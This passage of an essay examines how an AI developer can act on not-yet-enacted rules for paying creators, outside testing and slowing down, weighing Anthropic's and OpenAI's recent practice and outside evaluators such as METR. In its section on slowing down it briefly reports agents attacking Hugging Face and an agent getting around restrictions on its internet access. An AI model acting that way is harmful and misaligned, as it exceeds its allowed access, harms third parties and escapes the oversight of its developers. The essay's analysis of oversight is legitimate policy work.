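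A better method is to let creators refuse. In collective licensing, an organisation negotiates on behalf of many authors, and under a voluntary scheme each author decides whether to join. Smith (2025), in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, thinks that such schemes can play a valuable role and that the time is right for experiments with private agreements, since no standard form of licence has emerged. The developer could start such an experiment without waiting for a statute. Authors who joined would have a say in the terms, which they would not have if the developer just sent them money.

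A partial remedy can also prevent a better one. *Against AI Half Measures* (Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, 2025) warns American lawmakers about measures too weak or indecisive for the risks of AI, which may fail to protect people while giving the impression that lawmakers have done enough. It identifies four common kinds: transparency, technical improvements such as reducing bias, standards that companies set for themselves, and giving individuals more control over their data. For example, a company's ethics board offers little protection if it has no authority to change a product.

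Hartzog and colleagues do not reject these measures, and they call some of them vital. They object to using them as standalone protections instead of as parts of a broader strategy. They also complain that lawmakers who go straight to weak safeguards never ask whether some AI systems should exist at all.

Their advice needs adjusting for a company, because a single developer, unlike a legislature, cannot enact a complete rule. Hiring testers may be the most it can do about the testing rule this year, but it can control how it describes the tests. If it tells legislators that its tests have no power to block a release and that it still wants a law, they are less likely to mistake the tests for a substitute. If its lobbyists cite the same tests as proof that no law is necessary, the developer is using a useful first step to obstruct the law.

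### The three rules compared

The table applies the criteria to the developer in the running example.

| Ideal rule | Distance | Urgency | Immediate realisation | What the developer should do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The law requires nothing, but the effects of paying people are easy to predict. | High for creators who have lost their living, and lower for others whose work the company used. | Good if creators help to set the terms and keep their right to claim more later, since rivals cannot cancel the benefit. | Pay creators, without treating 2% as exact. |
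| Testing | The law requires only a plan that the company writes. Outside testing is easy to picture, but the effects of a power to block releases are less certain. | High, because faults can injure people who never agreed to the risk. | Fair, because hired testers can find faults but cannot stop a release. | Hire testers, publish their findings and promise to accept their verdict, if it will keep the promise. |
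| Waiting | The law requires nothing, and nobody knows how five rivals would behave during a joint wait. | High if larger models could cause a serious accident. | Usually poor, because rivals may speed up and leave the public at greater risk. | Work for a joint wait, and wait alone only on good evidence that this would reduce the risk. |

Some of a regime's rules can therefore bind the developer while others do not. The rules can be separated here because the developer's payments and tests do most of their good without a waiting rule. Separating them would be a mistake if each worked only in combination with the others, as competition and the pollution charge did in the earlier example.

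Some criteria affect these verdicts more than others. Waiting is about as urgent as testing, but the verdicts differ because a company can look for faults alone, while a joint wait requires other companies to take part. Removing the column on distance would not change any verdict. Distance is more useful for deciding how far to trust the column on immediate realisation, where the entry for payment describes a familiar transaction and the entry for waiting is a forecast of what four competitors will do.

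The verdicts can change with the facts. For example, if three of the four rivals offered to wait, the developer might have to wait too.

### An urgent need with a poor remedy

The criteria conflict when a need is urgent but everything the developer could do about it quickly is unsatisfactory. Rawls considered an extreme case of this kind, in which city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war agree by treaty to enslave them instead. He thought the treaty might be defensible as an advance on killing them, though he rejected any attempt to justify slavery by its benefits to others.

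His defence holds only if free citizens of more or less equal states accept the arrangement, all of them run the risk of capture, the slavery is not hereditary, and the captors do not treat slaves too severely. He also expected the states to eventually abandon the practice and exchange prisoners instead, because they would rather have their own people back than keep slaves.

The developer could face a much milder conflict over payment. Suppose it has set aside $200 million for creators but needs two years to find out whose work trained its models. Meanwhile, 4,000 illustrators and writers can show that their income has collapsed and they are about to lose their homes. The developer could pay each of them $5,000 now, at a cost of $20 million. This would be a poor version of the payment rule, because some of the 4,000 would receive more than their work was worth to the company, others would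 receive less, and many creators whose work it used would get nothing for two years.

Urgency favours paying now, since a larger cheque in two years will not prevent an eviction next month. But the terms matter as much as the amount. If the form requires recipients to give up any later claim, an illustrator who accepts $5,000 loses $7,000 if her proper share turns out to be $12,000. Her signature does not show that the terms were acceptable, because someone facing eviction would probably accept bad terms too. The waiver also makes later reform harder, because those who signed it would have less to gain from a payment law.

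The developer should therefore pay the $5,000 as an advance on whatever it turns out to owe, without asking for a waiver. If a recipient turns out to be owed less, she keeps the difference. An organisation run by creators could check who qualifies, and the other $180 million should stay in the fund. The payment is still rough and incomplete, but it is much better than leaving people to lose their homes while the developer improves its records. The developer wrote the form, so it cannot excuse a waiver by saying that only a poor remedy was available.

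An urgent need does not justify a remedy that makes it worse. If waiting alone would raise the risk of a serious accident from 10% to 11%, as in one of the earlier cases, then the worse the accident would be, the stronger the reason not to wait alone. People in an emergency often feel that they must do something, and a company under public pressure may choose the most visible action.

### Weighing without a common scale

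Critics can object that the three criteria have no common unit. Suppose the developer can spend its remaining budget of $20 million on outside testing or on grants to creators. It scores testing 8 out of 10 for urgency and 4 for how satisfactory the result would be. It scores the grants 5 and 8. If both criteria count equally, the grants win by 13 points to 12. If urgency counts double, testing wins by 20 to 18. The criteria don't determine which weighting is correct.

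Moen raises a similar problem for Rawls's way of ranking injustices. Closeness to the ideal depends on what we measure, so anyone who gives up Rawls's strict order needs a measure of overall justice, and defenders of ideal theory have not supplied one. Keeping the strict order would avoid the need for such a measure, but it would mean accepting the results that Zanitelli finds unbearable.

The difficulty is real but smaller than it looks. Some choices need no weighing, because one option is at least as good by every criterion. For example, paying creators through an organisation they control meets the same need as paying them from a list the company draws up, and creators have more reason to accept the arrangement. In other cases, people can agree on a decision without agreeing on exact weights. With the scores above, testing comes out ahead if urgency gets more than one and a third times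 the weight of satisfactoriness, so someone who gives it twice the weight and someone who gives it five times the weight can both vote for testing.

The developer could also use each criterion for a different decision instead of adding up points. It could use urgency to decide which needs to consider first, then ask whether the available remedy is satisfactory enough to act on. It could use distance to decide how much evidence to demand before relying on a forecast. This method still doesn't determine what to do if two needs are equally urgent, both remedies are adequate and the money covers only one. Moen allows that people who know the context well might work out what to do in such cases, but they would then not be relying on a general rule from ideal theory.

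### A company judging its own case

A company can use each criterion as an excuse to avoid an expensive rule. It can call the rule too remote, deny that the need is urgent, or claim that the part it could follow would not be satisfactory. A developer that applies these criteria by itself is judging its own case, which Rawls counted as a violation of natural justice.

AI companies' existing safety commitments have a similar fault, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The companies define the risks, choose the criteria, evaluate themselves and interpret the results, and they do not have to justify their decisions in any forum. Several companies have delayed or restricted a release because of their own evaluations, so self-assessment does not always favour the company. But when it does, the people affected have no practical way to contest the assessment.

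One remedy is for the developer to submit its verdicts to an outside panel that includes creators, independent engineers and members of the public. The developer would publish the panel's findings and reply to them within a month. It should not choose the members alone or be able to dismiss them. The panel could not force the developer to pay or to stop training, so it would not replace a regulator, but the developer would at least have to give its reasons to people who are free to reject them.

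The developer can also state in advance what would change its decision. In January it might announce that it will not wait alone because it expects its rivals to speed up, but that it will wait if an independent group of forecasters puts the chance of a speed-up below 50%. If the forecasters settle on 35% in June and the developer keeps training, everyone can see that it has changed its standard.

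A company can abuse this method by choosing conditions that will never hold, so the panel should ask how likely each condition is. The company should also be allowed to change its mind honestly, since it may learn something in March that it could not have known in January. It should publish any change and the reason for it at once, before it knows what the forecasters will conclude.

A public record would also help. Rawls observed that because judges have to treat similar cases alike, they find it harder to justify biased decisions plausibly as cases accumulate. A developer that publishes its verdicts for several years will come under similar pressure. If it treats urgency as decisive whenever a remedy brings good publicity, but as unimportant whenever a remedy would delay a launch, critics can ask whether the cases differ in any way besides how they affect the developer's interests.

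### Rights that the criteria leave out

Suppose the developer could find most of its models' dangerous faults by secretly reading users' conversations about their health. The need is urgent, the method would work immediately, and it would bring the company closer to the level of safety the testing rule is meant to achieve. But many people would say that users have a right to privacy that no benefit should override.

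A defender of the criteria might reply that this treatment is not a satisfactory remedy because the users could not accept it. That reply gives the right answer in this case, but it makes acceptability one consideration among others, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. A firmer reply is to rule out violations of rights first and apply the three criteria only to the remaining options.

Moen suggests ruling out reforms that deny people who are doing their part the basic liberties or opportunities they would have under full compliance. These people have no more than their fair share and are not responsible for others having less. Moen cites the political theorist Robert Taylor, who concludes from this that a society may train and mentor members of disadvantaged groups but may not use quotas that deny other people opportunities. By the same reasoning, the developer may not take away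 the privacy of users who have done nothing wrong, assuming the ideal regime would protect it.

Moen treats fairness as one consideration among several, and he uses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford to show why. Two boats each carry enough life jackets to rescue a whole group of swimmers, and one boat leaves without helping. If fairness always came first, the other boat would be allowed to save only half the swimmers, its share under full compliance, and abandon the rest, which hardly anyone would accept.

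Like the famine fund, the example counts against treating a fair share as a fixed limit. It gives us much less reason to think that the boat's crew could throw a passenger overboard to make room. A developer that wants to put a list of rights before the three criteria should therefore list the protections other people have against it, such as protection from deception and deliberate injury, and leave out its own profit margin.

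Rights can also require payments that urgency alone would not. Bruenig objects to applying Scanlon's argument to cash transfers because he thinks they are income that belongs to the recipients, not aid. He thinks a society that objects to people spending their income on monuments should ban this for everyone, rich or poor. His point holds for debts whether or not he is right about cash transfers. If the developer owes a wealthy novelist $500 for using her books, it may not give her money to a poorer illustrator, though it can pay the illustrator first if it cannot pay both this month.

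## What AI developers have done about rules that do not yet exist

Companies that train advanced AI models have made decisions about payment, testing and waiting. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published the rules he would like legislators to enact and a list of what the company already does without them. OpenAI, its main rival and the maker of ChatGPT, has promised to match one of Anthropic's steps.

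### Paying for training data

American copyright law lets people use a protected work without permission if the use is fair, which depends on factors including the purpose of the use, how much of the work they copy and the effect on its market. In 2025 two federal courts in California applied this test to companies that had trained models on books. *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) summarises the rulings. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that copying books to train Claude was fair use if Anthropic had bought them, but not if it had downloaded them from pirate websites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, on very similar facts, another court held that Meta's use of pirated books was fair, but added that the writers who sued might have won with better evidence.

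Existing law is a less definite standard than it looks when courts have only begun to apply an old statute to a new technology. A company that wanted to do exactly what the law required could hardly have known what that was.

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the class action brought by authors and publishers. The Romanian outlet G4Media, in *„Cred că mă testați”*, gave the rate as $3,000 for each book the company had accessed illegally, which implies about 500,000 books. The payment therefore corresponds to the part of the ruling Anthropic lost, not to training on books it had bought, which the court allowed. The ruling left open whether companies may train on public websites.

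The settlement is a poor example of unilateral compliance, though it is sometimes cited as a first step towards a payment rule. Anthropic paid after authors sued it and a court ruled against it on the pirated copies. Objecting to taking a book from a pirate site when it is for sale also requires no theory of the ideal regime. The ordinary duty not to take what belongs to others is enough, at least for people who think that copying a book takes something from its author.

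*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) proposes a law that goes much further. It would give copyright holders an additional exclusive right, a "learnright," to license the use of their work for AI training. A company would need a licence to train on even a book it had bought, because AI systems can process vast amounts of text far faster and more cheaply than any human reader.

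Pasquale and colleagues are mainly concerned with fairness. An artist with a distinctive style may be unable to sell new work when a model can imitate it for almost nothing. News publishers lose advertising revenue when people read a model's paraphrase instead of visiting their websites, even though the paraphrase breaks no copyright law. Their proposal would give creators a share of the revenue and leave the price largely to the market.

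Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*, think the best regime would include no such right. They start from the purpose of copyright in the US Constitution, to promote progress. New ideas are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to share, so the law should restrict sharing only when doing so leads to more new ideas in the long run.

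Goldstein and Salib argue that protection against training fails this test no matter how good the models become. If Claude writes bad poetry, people will keep buying poems by human poets, so those poets need no protection from its training. If Claude writes good poetry cheaply, the public no longer needs to grant poets a monopoly to get new poems. They admit that AI systems might outdo poets in every existing style but be unable to invent a new one, and that poets would then have little incentive to invent styles for companies to copy. They reply that the law could protect only provably novel work, or that AI companies could pay people by contract to produce it, as the companies already do for other training data.

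Goldstein and Salib also reject the argument from fairness. They argue that janitors at Anthropic, accountants at the company that makes its chips, and the parents of its engineers all contributed to Claude, yet none has a claim to a share of the profits. Similarly, the Velvet Underground influenced David Bowie and Nirvana but earned no royalties from those artists' albums. For people who lose their jobs to AI, Goldstein and Salib prefer a basic income paid from general taxes, since customer service workers have no copyrights to protect them.

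The comparison with janitors and accountants is weak because they agreed to do their jobs for a known wage, whereas the authors never had a chance to refuse. The band is a better comparison, since it did not agree to be imitated either, and hardly anyone thinks Bowie owed it money. The main dispute is whether training a model is more like copying an album or learning from one, and Pasquale and colleagues answer it by pointing to the scale and speed of machine learning. Goldstein and Salib's argument is also about what copyright should protect, so it does not show that a company has no moral reason to share its profits with the people whose work it used.

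Farboodi and colleagues think both free use and strong property rights would fail. In their model, many creators produce approximate answers to the same question, and each can make her answer more precise at a rising cost. A single AI company collects and combines the answers. If it can take them for free, creators have no reason to produce any. If it must buy them from creators with strong property rights, creators produce some, but the combined answer is only half as precise as would be best for society, even when negotiating costs nothing.

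A simplified case shows where the half can come from. Suppose an extra unit of quality in a creator's work is worth $10 to the company. Her first units cost her almost nothing, but each costs about $1 more than the one before, so it would be best if she produced 10. The company, however, sets one price for all the units. At a price of *p* dollars she will produce *p* units, so the company's profit is

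*p*(10 − *p*),

which is largest when *p* is 5. She therefore produces 5 units instead of 10. If other creators' work is so similar that an extra unit of hers is worth only $4, the best price for the company is $2 and she produces 2.

Pasquale and colleagues think markets would share revenue fairly because AI systems can learn from many sources. Farboodi and colleagues think the overlap between creators' work drives prices down, because a creator who sells her own work also sells part of what the AI company could have learned from everyone else's. They find that the most original creators suffer most. Their precision falls by about half compared with the optimum, while that of conventional creators hardly falls.

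The paper is a preliminary draft, and some of its assumptions are unrealistic. Creators in the model can sell only to the AI company, not to readers, so they stop working when it pays nothing. The company is also the only buyer, and in the simplified case the halving comes from its power to set the price. Creators would do better if several companies bid for the same work. Farboodi and colleagues suspect that later AI models would get worse as original creators gave up, but they have not yet proved it.

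Their remedy is a form of collective licensing. AI companies would pay a licensing organisation a high fixed fee for access and a low fee for each use, and the organisation would pay creators a bonus for original work. They worry that if creators ran the organisation by majority vote, the majority, whose work is conventional, might abolish the bonus.

This is a mild example of the theory of the second best. Strengthening property rights achieves less than people expect if the buyer keeps its market power, but creators in the model still do better with strong rights than with none. This result gives creators a reason to bargain together, but it gives a company no reason to withhold payment.

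To act as if the best payment regime already existed, a developer would first have to decide which of these proposals is best. It can partly avoid this choice by looking for payments that people on each side could accept. For example, it could commission new work from willing authors at a price they negotiate through their own organisation. Goldstein and Salib approve of paying by contract, Pasquale and colleagues want creators to be able to sell licences, and Farboodi and colleagues want them to bargain collectively. The developer would still have to decide what it owes for work it has already used.

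### Outside testing

American states have made some rules about transparency but few about outside testing. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes as transparency bills. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

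Companies can satisfy such a law without changing much. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a document separate from its own safety policy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that the company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and another "for real." A firm that treats the law as a minimum might sensibly keep its own stricter rules out of a legal filing. But the public can then legally hold the company only to the weaker document.

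In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, a slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. According to The Decoder, he argued that transparency was no longer enough. He wants qualified third parties to test advanced models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. The proposal is close to the testing rule in the running example.

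In September 2026, Anthropic voluntarily committed to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said the evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. He argued that a company's promise to slow down is worth little unless someone can verify it, and that banks already work alongside supervisors who have desks in their offices. He also wanted governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors.

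The arrangement began in October with six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic planned three tiers of access.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Material for a narrow investigation | Findings that Anthropic approves |
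| Second | More information | Findings without approval, apart from redactions that they can publicly challenge |
| Third, only METR so far | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Much the same as the second tier |

Anthropic can remove information only if it falls into narrow categories fixed in advance, so METR can publish criticism that Anthropic dislikes. METR can also tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified. The announced terms cover access and publication, but they do not give METR the power to stop a release or a training run.

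The terms are still a real improvement on earlier practice. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was confidential, so it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. The article said that nobody should call this work an audit. Two years ago a developer could mention its outside testers without readers ever learning what they thought. <br>

Negotiations over the new arrangement were difficult. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open. The details a company most wants to hide may be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists economic and operational independence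 among Anthropic's conditions for evaluators, but an evaluator that hopes to keep its access still has a reason to soften its criticism.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist John Strand called the arrangement exactly the type of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell, another specialist, also welcomed it but warned that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while METR's six people have to read an enormous number of internal documents and also design their own tests. Krell would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable, which seems fair.

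The step influenced other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said that OpenAI would bring in evaluators with similar access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's report on the signing called it legally unenforceable.

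Amodei calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. He claims that after a few such conversations, other companies nearly always become much more interested in that practice. We have only his account of this, and OpenAI's pledge has not yet produced a working team of evaluators. Still, both are evidence against the assumption that rivals will ignore what one company does alone. Rivals are presumably more willing to copy a step that reduces their privacy somewhat than one that makes them fall behind in the race.

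thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy has two effects. The company has more influence over safety practices when it leads the field, so it tries to stay ahead, and this encourages its rivals to build more powerful models as well as to adopt better safeguards. Amodei acknowledges the tension, and says that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

Evaluators who can publish their findings but can't block a release are more useful than the fictional developer's private testers, but the company still makes the final decision. Anthropic could promise to accept the evaluators' verdict, but it has already dropped some earlier commitments from its safety policy.

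### Slowing down

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. The policy sorted models into levels, and Anthropic committed to defining the fourth level before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that by May 2025 the company was releasing a model under third-level protections without having fully met its original commitment. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It also said that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level, although these were less detailed than it had first promised.

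Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made a larger change. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

One argument for the new condition is that a lone pause may protect nobody unless the company is well ahead. But the old pledge also covered the danger from Anthropic's own models, which remains even when a competitor is close behind. Anthropic wrote the pledge itself, could have predicted in 2023 that competitors would catch up, and now judges for itself whether its lead is significant. A company that makes an unconditional promise and adds conditions when the promise becomes hard to keep should expect people to rely less on its next one.

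Some of the pauses in 2026 followed incidents at the companies that paused. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped another training run after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It then announced a broader pause for its most capable models. After incidents involving its own models, Anthropic stopped some external cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

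A company can justify such a pause by the ordinary duty not to cause harm, without a theory of ideal regimes. If a factory's machine injures someone, the owner should switch it off until engineers find the fault, whatever other factories do. These pauses are therefore evidence that companies sometimes recognise this duty, but not that any company has accepted a waiting rule.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed more broadly that every leading AI company should "act as if" the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026,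 he believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

However, he did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. His plan began with evaluators, and the slowdown would come from agreements among companies in democratic countries, followed by negotiations with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compared him with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. It argued that the two agreed about the danger, but that the only thing Anthropic would do by itself was let others watch. It also noted that competitors would need an exemption from US antitrust law to discuss limits on their progress. A joint wait in the running example faces the same obstacle.

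Within three months the company had taken some steps alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from a November start to January. He said it would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour, and would extend the delay if the work was not good enough by then. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement, adds that Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay, which distinguishes it from the earlier pauses. Amodei described the company's measures as first steps towards following the legislation he was proposing.

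Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles that Anthropic's CEO wants in AI legislation. Comparing them with the company's current practice shows how much of such a regime it has tried to follow on its own.

| Subject | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it, and publication of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
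| Testing and audits | Tests by an agency or approved third party, with authorities able to block release, training or internal use | Works with outside evaluators, without announcing any power for them to block |
| Embedded evaluators | Access close to that of employees | Gives six METR staff such access, with exceptions |
| Self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps improve the next one, which an agency could extend | Waits 14 days as a trial, with safety and security work exempt |
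| Pace | Authorities can stop training or deployment if safeguards do not match a model's abilities | Has delayed one training run by at least six weeks, and decides when to start it |

The 14-day wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. Even if he thinks 60 days is the least that would be safe, a shorter wait can still be useful if researchers spend it studying the new model before using it to build another. The six-week delay has a similar advantage over the bare pause in the running example, because better protection against theft makes Anthropic's own model safer even if every rival keeps training. In effect, the company has chosen the parts of a waiting rule that do some good even when no other company follows them.

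Outsiders cannot easily tell how much good this does. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. It had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its 26 October stock market flotation filing, where it described the delay as a commercial risk to investors, while the November essay presented it as an example to the industry. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably did move, since a false statement to investors could bring legal trouble.

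METR's staff could help answer this objection by confirming the dates and checking how Anthropic used the exemption. Amodei's original argument for embedded evaluators was that they could verify promises to slow down, so this would be a good early test of the arrangement. These checks would not answer the complaint that the company alone decides when the delay should end.

Accounts also differ on how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up half its lead. Tech Trenches notes that the company kept launching products in the meantime and that its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although purchases by index funds may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic gave up little, the delay could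 still have been right, but it would be weaker evidence that the company would keep the same rule when doing so hurt.

There is also little sign that rivals slowed down in response. Google released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November, which shows that Amodei's September call had not stopped competitors from moving quickly. The releases came before he announced the delay, so they are not evidence of how Google reacted to it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call but doubted that research itself would slow, according to Outlook India. He thought companies might instead withhold new abilities from the public, which would do little to slow the use of AI inside a company to help build its successors.

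Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable." One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, which is a version of the argument that others will do it anyway. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. This is a useful question because the fear of losing to an authoritarian state is not a reason to oppose a pause that also binds that state. If Amodei would still oppose it, he would have to rely on his other two reasons.

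### A company that campaigns for its own regulation

Anthropic's advocacy attracts suspicion because the company would be subject to the rules it proposes and might profit from them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused one of its founders of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere and that the two sides really disagreed about the technology. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, adds that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so he did not invent them to protect a lead.

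A developer can sincerely support rules that turn out to be bad. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, thinks expensive requirements would favor companies with large legal teams. He also complains that Amodei explains at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off. The first objection is weaker against rules that apply only to companies at or near the frontier, since few of those are small, though such rules could still make it harder for other companies to get there. The second applies to almost any regime that can block releases, including the ideal one in the running example.

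Other critics think Anthropic asks for too little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, argues that a draft federal bill leaked from the company was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin objected that it would also have made it very hard for the government to block a company's systems. He raised this alongside Anthropic's weakened safety policy and its heavy spending on faster AI research.

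Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including supporting SB 53, delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that Anthropic lost money or influence by these decisions, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic supports safety only when it loses nothing by doing so. It does not address Calvin's objection to the bill, since a company can make sacrifices and still draft a bad law.

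The November essay's position on state law differed from the leaked draft's. Amodei wrote that a federal statute should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect companies from negligence suits. thezvi strongly agreed with both points. Legislators can now compare what the company's lobbyists ask for with this public statement.

The prospects for any such law are uncertain. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the September call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins," and that China's *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei had written that because passing laws takes time, companies "can and should voluntarily work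 together to set standards" while they campaign for legislation.
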